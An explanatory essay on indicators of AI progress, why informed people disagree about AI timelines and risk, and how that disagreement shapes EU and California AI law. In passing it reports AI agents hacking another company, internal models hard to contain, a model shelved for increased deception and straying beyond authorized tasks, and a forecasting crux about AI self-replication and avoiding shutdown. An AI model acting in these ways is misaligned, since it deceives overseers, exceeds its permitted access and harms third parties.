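They also reject "fast takeoff", a sudden runaway growth in AI capability. That is a prediction about invention, so adoption figures can't test it.

### Effects that need no diffusion

Automated AI research could skip most of the slow steps between inventing a technology and using it, because an AI company that builds its next model with its current one is the inventor, the product maker and the customer. At OpenAI, agents' total running time was below researchers' total working time before June 2026. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for each human workday, and in October they averaged 5.7 per researcher.

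In the introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) describes a widespread belief in the AI world that AI self-improvement will end in a fast takeoff, but doubts it. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki takes the danger seriously enough to have called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

Bottlenecks also limit the pace of AI research inside the labs. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents produced between January and August. Frontier models can't yet automate AI research, according to InnovationEval, a new test from Epoch AI. Still, while OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6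 Astra that they were asked about, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Whether it succeeds depends on how hard these bottlenecks are to overcome, and hardly at all on how widely other industries use AI.

Misuse doesn't require wide adoption, because one capable group can do great damage. The most direct evidence so far is reassuring, since Epoch AI found that the number of cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors. Safeguards may have worked, defenders may have used the same models to fix their software, or criminals may have been slow to change their methods.

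If the number of attacks stays flat for a few months, that is weak evidence about rare disasters. If a catastrophic attack happens once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in four months is 72%. If AI tripled the rate, the chance of seeing none would still be 37%. Falling prices also increase the number of possible attackers. An attack that only a government could afford to run on today's models might be within a gang's budget in two years.

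### Whether the reported advances are hype

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that models are improving quickly, but the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender doubt the advances themselves. In *「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese version of a September 2026 article for *MIT Technology Review*, they argue that AI companies repeatedly exaggerate their results, which look different once independent experts examine them. They attribute the summer's hacking incidents to poor security and say the mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than they seemed. They add that talk of "runaway" models makes the products look powerful and shifts blame from the company to its software.

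Their claim about mathematics no longer held by the end of autumn. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months later, and people with no stake in Anthropic confirmed it. The result was new, even if the proof draws on older ideas.

Other announcements justify some of their caution. OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results on October 6. The next day, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to the company's revision history, which The Rundown AI cites. But the errors came to light quickly because OpenAI had published the work in a form that others could check.

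Poor security and capable agents can both help explain a successful hack. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even if security there was weak, an agent still had to find the weakness and use it. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, which would have been an expensive way to get publicity. Gebru and Bender's point about responsibility holds either way, because a company is answerable for what its software does, however capable the software is.

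Their advice to rely on independent experts is most useful where nobody outside the company has been able to check its claims. Outsiders can check a proof in Lean themselves, but they have to trust Anthropic's account of Claude's share of its research. Not all company statements exaggerate AI progress. Google reported no significant acceleration of its research, although that finding also suited the company if the opposite one would have required stricter safeguards.

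### What each indicator can warn of

Someone who watches a single indicator will be well prepared for some risks and blind to others.

| Indicator | Can warn of | Cannot warn of |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and time horizons | Abilities that a few skilled people could misuse | When ordinary workplaces will change |
| AI companies' data on their own research | Automation of AI research | Misuse by outsiders |
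| Counts of cyber incidents | A rise in common attacks | A first catastrophic attack |
| Use by firms and workers | Coming changes in jobs and skills | A fast takeoff inside one company |
| Output, profits and employment | Economic disruption that has already begun | Sudden harm of any kind |

Benchmarks give the earliest warning but also the most false alarms, because many abilities that appear in tests take years to matter or never do. More open-ended tests could reduce the false alarms. Kapoor welcomed METR's recent move toward such tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, Newsroom America reports.

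Economic statistics rarely show harm from AI where there is none, but they show real harm too late to prevent it. Unemployment is also the wrong measure for deciding when a government should prepare for automated AI research, because a company could automate its laboratory without dismissing anyone.

Public data are best on the effects of AI that appear most slowly. Statistical agencies survey businesses every two weeks, but only the AI companies know how much of their own research is done by AI, and they choose what to publish. Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, wants Anthropic to release data as detailed as OpenAI's. OpenAI, which is trying to build an automated researcher, wants the law to require all such companies to track their progress publicly.

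## Why people who look at the same technology keep disagreeing

Naam and OpenAI both want AI companies to publish more about their own research, but more data would reduce disagreement only if missing data is causing it. A theorem from 1976 helps distinguish the possible causes because it gives conditions under which two people cannot disagree.

### When disagreement is impossible

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann considered two people with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. Each then sees some evidence the other does not and forms a new probability, called a posterior. Aumann proved that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, those posteriors must be equal, even if they never share their evidence.

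Suppose Ines and Karl each think there is a 50% chance that a new model can finish a month-long project alone. Each privately runs one test, which a model passes 80% of the time if it has this ability and 20% of the time if it lacks it. The model passes Ines's test and fails Karl's, so she moves to 80% and he moves to 20%. They then tell each other only these percentages. Each can work out the other's result from the number, and because the results cancel out, both return to 50%. If the model had passed both tests, each would have said 80%, then moved to 94% on hearing the other's figure. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion a "powerful summary" of everything that person knows.

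The proof relies on an average. Let M be everything that is common knowledge between Ines and Karl, and suppose it includes Ines's estimate of 70%. Then any private evidence she could have, consistent with M, would lead her to 70%. The probability of the event given M alone is the average over those cases, so it is also 70%. If Karl's estimate is also common knowledge, it equals his probability given M for the same reason. With a shared prior, that probability is the same for both, so their estimates match.

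Real people rarely meet these conditions. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that the proof also needs assumptions Aumann left unstated. For example, it must be common knowledge between the two people that they share a prior and that each follows the rules of probability. Two people with identical priors can therefore keep disagreeing if each suspects the other of bias. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that it is hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge.

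Private evidence alone can't keep Ines and Karl disagreeing, because each learns from the other's estimate. It can keep people disagreeing when some never hear the estimates of those who have the evidence, or don't believe them. People can also disagree because they start from different priors or make mistakes about what the evidence implies. All of these happen in arguments about AI.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

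AI companies use their models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff have found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest ones can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop, so even people with access to the private evidence disagree about what to conclude from it.

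Even a short delay before release matters when progress is fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a company uses a model for six months before releasing it, its staff are using a model with a time horizon about three times as long as that of the model its customers have.

Outsiders also see an unrepresentative selection of models. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If companies hold back the models that behave worst, the public will see better behavior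 than the companies do. Staff at the two companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would widen that gap.

Many people haven't tried the best public models. They know AI from a free chatbot, which often runs a cheaper model, or from something they tried a year or two ago. Anyone who last seriously tried AI with GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025 used a model with a time horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's revised tasks. A year later, the best public models had a horizon of roughly a working week, about eleven times as long, though METR had changed its tasks again by then. The median OpenAI researcher has seen what $2,400 worth of agents can do in a day, but few people outside the AI companies have.

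Differences in experience probably explain some of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. They can't explain all of it, because the two groups largely agree about what AI can do now.

### Warnings from people who may profit from them

Employees could close much of this gap by telling outsiders what they expect, if outsiders believed them. But a company that calls its models dangerously capable is also telling investors and customers that they are powerful, and it may gain from new rules. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some chief executives of seeking regulation that would protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* quotes the commentator Daniel Faggella, who compares AI companies' talk of safety to oil companies' talk of cutting emissions.

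Bayes' rule shows how much a suspected motive weakens a warning. The odds of a claim after hearing some evidence are the odds before, multiplied by this ratio:

probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false

Suppose a listener thinks a company would warn of a danger with 90% probability if the danger were real and 60% probability if it were not. A warning then multiplies the listener's odds that the danger is real by only 1.5 (0.9/0.6), which raises a 20% probability to 27%.

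Silence would change this listener's estimate more than a warning would. The company would have a 10% chance of staying silent if the danger were real and a 40% chance if it were not, so silence would divide the odds of danger by four and lower the estimate from 20% to 6%. Repeating the warning adds little, because the company's motive for the tenth warning is probably the same as its motive for the first.

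Actions that cost a company money are more persuasive than statements. If a company would shelve a finished model with 30% probability when the danger is real and 5% when it isn't, shelving one multiplies the odds that the danger is real by six. A listener who thought the danger was 20% likely would then think it 60% likely. This is a reason to take the GPT-6.1 Astra decision more seriously than a speech about risk. It isn't conclusive, because a company might also drop a disappointing product and give safety as the reason.

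The same warning can make one reasonable person more worried and another less. Someone who thinks companies talk about danger mainly when they need attention might expect a warning 50% of the time if the danger is real and 75% if it isn't, so each new warning would make this person less worried. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy conversations often treated human-level AI as a fantasy or a "marketing ploy", while engineers at the companies were seriously trying to build it. Forecasters also discount what company leaders say. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

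### Different starting points

People who see the same evidence, trust it equally and reason correctly can still disagree widely if they started with different beliefs. Suppose a new result is five times as likely if AI will soon automate its own research as if it won't. Someone who gave that automation a 50% chance before the result moves to 83%, while someone who gave it 2% moves to 9%. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly, and the gap between their estimates grew from 48 percentage points to 74.

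Their estimates converge if more evidence of the same strength arrives. After four independent results of this kind, the estimates are 99.8% and 93%. But strong, independent results are uncommon, and the two people may have to act long before they see a fourth.

Some of the disagreement starts from beliefs about history rather than about AI. Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't believe it can or will. They trace much of the division to three questions: whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what path technological progress follows over the long run.

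The last question affects how people read METR's chart. A skeptic can accept every data point on it and still expect the curve to flatten, as growth in most technologies eventually does. The inventor Ray Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but he thinks a new one then takes over and improves faster, so overall progress stays exponential. Both views fit the data so far. An earlier forecast gives some reason for caution about Kurzweil's view. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His forecast failed, but one extrapolation from coal is weak evidence about AI.

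*What Are the Real Questions in AI?* argues that many policy disputes that look like conflicts of values come from such unstated factual assumptions. It contrasts two predictions from 2023. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output. Cowen's best guess was that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. A person could consistently hold both views, since one is a best guess and the other is a 15% chance of something extreme. But someone who plans for the most likely outcome will want very different laws from someone who plans for the 15% chance.

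### Misjudging growth and uneven ability

People also make mistakes in reasoning about evidence, and a well-documented one is underestimating exponential growth. In the classic experiments, published in 1975 as *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution over five years, with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate its value five years later. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them didn't help, and neither did everyday experience of growing quantities. Wagenaar and Han Timmers reported another result in the title of their 1978 paper, *Extrapolation of Exponential Time Series Is Not Enhanced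 by Having More Data Points*.

The same error would distort a forecast of AI. If the time horizon grows from one hour to ten in a year, a person who adds another nine hours expects 19 hours a year later, while the exponential trend gives 100. Forecasts that keep moving in one direction are a sign of this kind of error, because a forecaster who regularly revises in the same direction should have moved further the first time. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, notes that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 put human-level AI in 2060, and those surveyed the next year put it in 2047.

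This explains disagreement among the public better than disagreement among specialists, who draw their charts on logarithmic scales and know the doubling times. The experiments also had a correct answer because the series followed a formula. AI progress may not follow one, so a low forecast may be a considered judgment that growth will slow.

AI's abilities are more uneven than people's, so someone may overestimate a model after seeing it prove a theorem, or underestimate it after seeing it fail at a simple office task. A person who can solve a hard mathematics problem can usually also run an errand. But Hastings-Woodhouse cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that it is easier to get computers to play checkers at an expert level than to perceive and move like a one-year-old. Some of the failures at office tasks are due to missing information rather than missing ability.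 For example, a model that writes excellent emails can't follow up on a conversation with a colleague if nobody has told it what was discussed.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

The most careful attempt to find out why informed people disagree about AI concerned its dangers rather than its pace. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports the results. The project recruited 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted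 mostly of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, many of them suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, where each tried to summarize the other's view. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the danger. The project produced about 250 ideas, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four.

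| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The debate changed estimates even less than it appears. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to the newly released GPT-4. Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement, since each group could summarize the other's best arguments well.

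The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. They disagreed about what would happen next. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045, and the skeptics gave 2450.

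The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two people who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and 22.9%. If the answer was yes, the gap between them would grow from 22.7 points to about 30, because the more worried person would become even more worried, and if it was no, the gap would shrink to about 19. When the two cases are weighted by how likely the pair thought them, the expected gap is about 21.5 points, only 5% smaller than before.

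No single question was likely to do much better. A person who reasons consistently can't expect to be persuaded, because anyone who did would already have changed their estimate. For example, a skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to it ever rising to 1%. The participants also judged each crux separately, so the project can't show how they would respond to several surprises at once.

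Surprisingly, impressive capabilities would mostly do little to change either group's view of the danger. The skeptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure. If it did, the median skeptic's estimate of the danger would rise only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group would become slightly less worried. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a historic advance in AI, but people like these could agree on its importance and still disagree about the danger almost as much as before.

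For both groups, the most informative question was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, but the median skeptic would not change theirs. Aumann's theorem suggests that such deference can be reasonable, because a trusted person's change of mind is evidence. But when each side treats only its own experts' opinions as evidence, new opinions can widen the disagreement.

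Rosenberg and colleagues also found deeper differences. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave more weight to such arguments and to cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out others. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* objected that this difference may come from the positions themselves rather than from temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while a skeptic can point to the past. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, regardless of which side has to make them.

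The study had 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. But its outcome is not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in various fields said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

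### What forecasters have learned since

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked some of the forecasts from its 2022 tournament, where it had recruited the skeptics. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad gold medal, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%. This supports the experts' view of AI progress, but how strongly depends on how independent the four results are. They favor the experts by a factor of about 2.5 if treated as one piece of evidence, or about 65 if treated as fully independent, which means multiplying the probabilities. The true factor is probably much closer to 2.5, because a single underestimate of AI progress would make all four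 forecasts too low.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green technology, so the superforecasters did not always predict slow change. Accuracy on short-term questions was also almost uncorrelated with views about existential risk. The forecasters' records so far are therefore little help in deciding whom to believe about 2100.

Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on AI's overall importance. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Events seem to have brought experts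 and superforecasters closer than eight weeks of argument did in 2023, though the people and the question were different. Most individuals still hardly changed their minds, with 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times staying within one point of their first forecast.

Respondents to the same survey also predicted when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR's results from November 2026 suggest that the best public models had already reached about this level. If so, all three median forecasts were too late, and the superforecasters' was the closest, the reverse of their record in the earlier tournament.

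The best crux from 2023 remains open. OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026, which is the kind of real-world demonstration skeptics had asked for, but the question also requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. To find better questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* and drew up 75 questions.

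### What more disclosure could change

Disclosure would help most where people disagree because they lack information. A company could announce that it has a stronger internal model, give its scores on public benchmarks and say how long staff have been using it, without revealing how it trained the model. It could also let more people try its best public models cheaply. Some evidence would remain private because details of training methods would help competitors, the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions to METR's report.

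Publishing more would reduce distrust less if the company chose what to publish. Listeners have little reason to be swayed by impressive figures if they think the company would release them whether or not they were representative. Releasing the same measures on a fixed schedule, whether the results were good or bad, would be more convincing, and so would having independent evaluators check the results. If checking cut the chance of a false warning from 60% to 10% and left the chance of a true one at 90%, a warning would multiply the odds by nine instead of 1.5. The listener who started at 20% would then move to 69% instead of 27%.

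Wagenaar and Timmers found that more data does not by itself correct misjudgments of growth, but presenting the data better might help. In a 2020 experiment about epidemics, *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases*, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when they saw doubling times instead of growth rates. An AI company could report that the length of tasks its models complete doubles every four months, and explain what that would mean in two years if the trend continued.

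Company disclosures can't remove differences in starting assumptions, though enough evidence can eventually outweigh them. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Company data are most directly relevant to the factual premises. They can also test some causal ones, such as whether more research labor produces better models, but no measurement can settle how much risk is acceptable.

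New evidence may also make a disagreement look larger before it shrinks, as it did for the two people who started at 50% and 2%. If a company published strong evidence of rapid progress and a poll then found opinion more divided, the skeptics might have raised their odds fivefold and still think the claim unlikely, so the poll wouldn't show that they had ignored the evidence.

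## What disagreement does to the timing and design of laws

Lawmakers often have to act before new evidence has narrowed their disagreement about how fast AI is advancing, and this can make their laws worse. If the right rule depends on what AI will be able to do when the rule applies, and the law takes years to write, lawmakers have to forecast AI progress over those years. If their forecasts differ enough to call for different rules, they may put off the decision or pass a law that fits only one forecast. Each step of this argument holds for only some laws.

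### Three problems of timing

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Waiting therefore allows harm in the meantime, as in the evidence dilemma, and also makes the remedy harder. For example, a government can require a developer to change a model before release, but nobody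 can recall the copies once the public has downloaded it.

Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than law. This can happen even when lawmakers know what is coming, since a parliament that knew exactly what AI would do in 2028 might still not pass its law until 2029. Legislating faster would not resolve the evidence dilemma, because parliament would still have to decide whether to act before the evidence is clear.

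### How far AI could advance before a law applies

Suppose lawmakers need 24 months to pass a law. The best public models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If this time horizon doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, it will grow by a factor of 2^(24/7), or about 11, before the law passes. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(24/3.6), or about 100. The new law would apply to models with a horizon of about 11 weeks on the slower trend and about two years on the faster one.

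Requiring a person to check each finished task might be enough when a task contains 11 weeks' worth of work. The check would be much weaker for two years' worth, because an early mistake could have spoiled everything built on it by the time anyone looked. Horizons this long are hard to interpret, but the gap between the two forecasts clearly depends on how long lawmakers take.

| Time to pass the law | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Ratio between the two |
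|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.2-fold | 4.7-fold | 2 |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 100-fold | 9 |
| 39 months | 48-fold | 1,800-fold | 38 |

The European Union has passed laws at both the fastest and the slowest of these speeds. Its main AI law, the AI Act, took about 39 months from proposal to publication. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and it will take full effect in 2028. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risks they posed. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series. The proposal predated ChatGPT, so if the Parliament had passed it within a few months, the law would not have included that chapter. Slow lawmaking made the forecasting problem harder, but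 it also gave lawmakers time to see what they had missed.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, took eight months from proposal to publication. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and the EU published it on July 24, 2026. Much of it postpones or simplifies existing duties, which is probably easier to agree on than new ones. But the law, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

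The ban did not depend on a forecast of AI progress, because these tools were already in wide use and the images do the same harm whether or not models keep improving. The first step of the argument therefore fails for a rule like this. The drawback is the one Collingridge described, since lawmakers acted only after the tools had spread and people had been hurt.

### The odds at which waiting becomes a mistake

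Even lawmakers who need a forecast may not need to agree on one. Suppose they can pass a strict safety rule now or wait two years and write a better one. The losses in this example are invented and include both the burden of the rule and the harm from AI.

| | Progress is slow | Progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the rule now | 30 | 40 |
| Wait two years | 10 | 100 |

If progress is slow, acting now costs 20 more than waiting, because companies pay for precautions that nobody needs yet. If it is fast, waiting costs 60 more. Let p be the probability of fast progress. The expected cost is 30 + 10p for acting now and 10 + 90p for waiting, and the two are equal when p is 25%. In general, the better choice changes at

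p = cost of acting too early / (cost of acting too early + cost of acting too late)

which here is 20 / (20 + 60).

A wide spread of forecasts about AI progress matters to a vote only if it includes the point at which the better choice changes. Suppose passing a rule now is the better choice once the chance of fast progress exceeds a threshold between 20% and 30%. Lawmakers who put the chance at 30% and 90% should both vote for the rule now, while one who puts it at 20% should not.

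That point depends on how much harm each choice would do, and people disagree about that too. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Someone who agrees might put the harm from acting now under slow progress at 130 rather than 30, and would then favor the rule only if the chance of fast progress were above 67%. Someone who fears a catastrophe might keep the 30 but put the harm from waiting under fast progress at 1,000, which would make the threshold 2%. These two people could both see a 50% chance of fast progress and still vote on opposite sides.

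The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate also disagreed mainly about how dangerous AI is, so agreeing on how fast it is advancing would probably not have led them to support the same policy.

### Why Europe postponed its rules

If disagreement about the pace of AI makes lawmakers delay, the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, ought to be a good example. The Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028.

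The preamble to the amendments gives administrative reasons for delaying the Act's rules. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules, and starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive. Official reasons can leave out political ones, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes the talk of "simplification" and competitiveness that surrounded the amendments. Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic because they gave Brussels more time without fixing the Act's problems, including its excessive demands on high-risk systems. Neither explanation involves a dispute about how fast AI is advancing.

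The delay was still a bet on the pace of AI, even if nobody described it that way. In 16 months, the time horizon grows about 5-fold on the slower trend and 22-fold on the faster one. Those figures overstate the stakes, because an employer screening applicants rarely needs a frontier model. The speed of adoption matters more, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, December 2027, can go on selling that type of system without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The faster such systems spread before then, the more of them will be exempt. Fast progress in capability could reduce that number, since companies that rebuild their products around newer models would lose the exemption.

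The EU did not postpone enforcement for the models themselves. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### Two ways for a computing threshold to age

The EU and California both use computing power to decide which AI models face the strictest rules. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also classify a model this way on other grounds. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Goodwin's *California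 Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties.

A threshold based on training operations is convenient for a regulator because a developer can count them before anyone has tested the model. But any fixed threshold becomes outdated, partly because computing power grows. If training runs grow fivefold a year, a developer now at a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about 17 months. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that California's law could come to cover many more developers than it does today. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably pass Europe's threshold in the coming months.

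Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, how soon could somebody produce it with 10^25, which does not exceed the European threshold?

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|
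| 2-fold | 3 years 4 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The first two rates are the ends of the range Bengio and colleagues cite. The others come from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a forum post with a median estimate of 16-fold and an average close to 60-fold. The higher estimates may be too high, because the analysis leaves out proprietary models without good data on computing power, and its author accepts that including them could make the decline less steep. Even so, a regulator might have more than three years to respond or less than one.

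A training-compute threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise about fivefold a year, while one meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as training methods improve. Starting from 10^25 operations, the first threshold would reach 2.5 × 10^26 after two years. If methods improve threefold a year, the second would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24, more than 200 times lower than the first. Two officials could therefore agree on every number about AI progress and still want to move the threshold in different directions, because they want the law to cover different models.

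In Europe, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the number on its own, without a new law. In February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold. Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update. Disagreement about pace does not explain this delay well, because both governments and experts thought the number was out of date.

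California's officials have less power to adjust the rules. In 2024, a California State Assembly committee proposed amending an earlier bill, SB 1047, to let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. A draft of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power over which developers the law covers, but legislators replaced it with a yearly report, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions, which only the legislature can change.

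Having the legislature act on each report keeps the decision with elected politicians and makes the law more predictable for companies, but it is slow. If the legislature takes a year to act on a report, the time horizon will have grown more than threefold on the slower trend and tenfold on the faster one.

### Cheaper use of the same capability

A training threshold also doesn't account for what people can do with a finished model. Models often give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, so the cost of running them affects how much a user can achieve. For this reason, Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that rules tied to a single input, such as training scale, are likely to be incomplete.

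That cost is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found the 13-fold yearly decline that Stewart summarized. In one example, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

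At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about 45-fold in that time. It fell faster in the example because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. A regulator therefore has the least time to react just after an ability appears, when there is also the least evidence about its risks.

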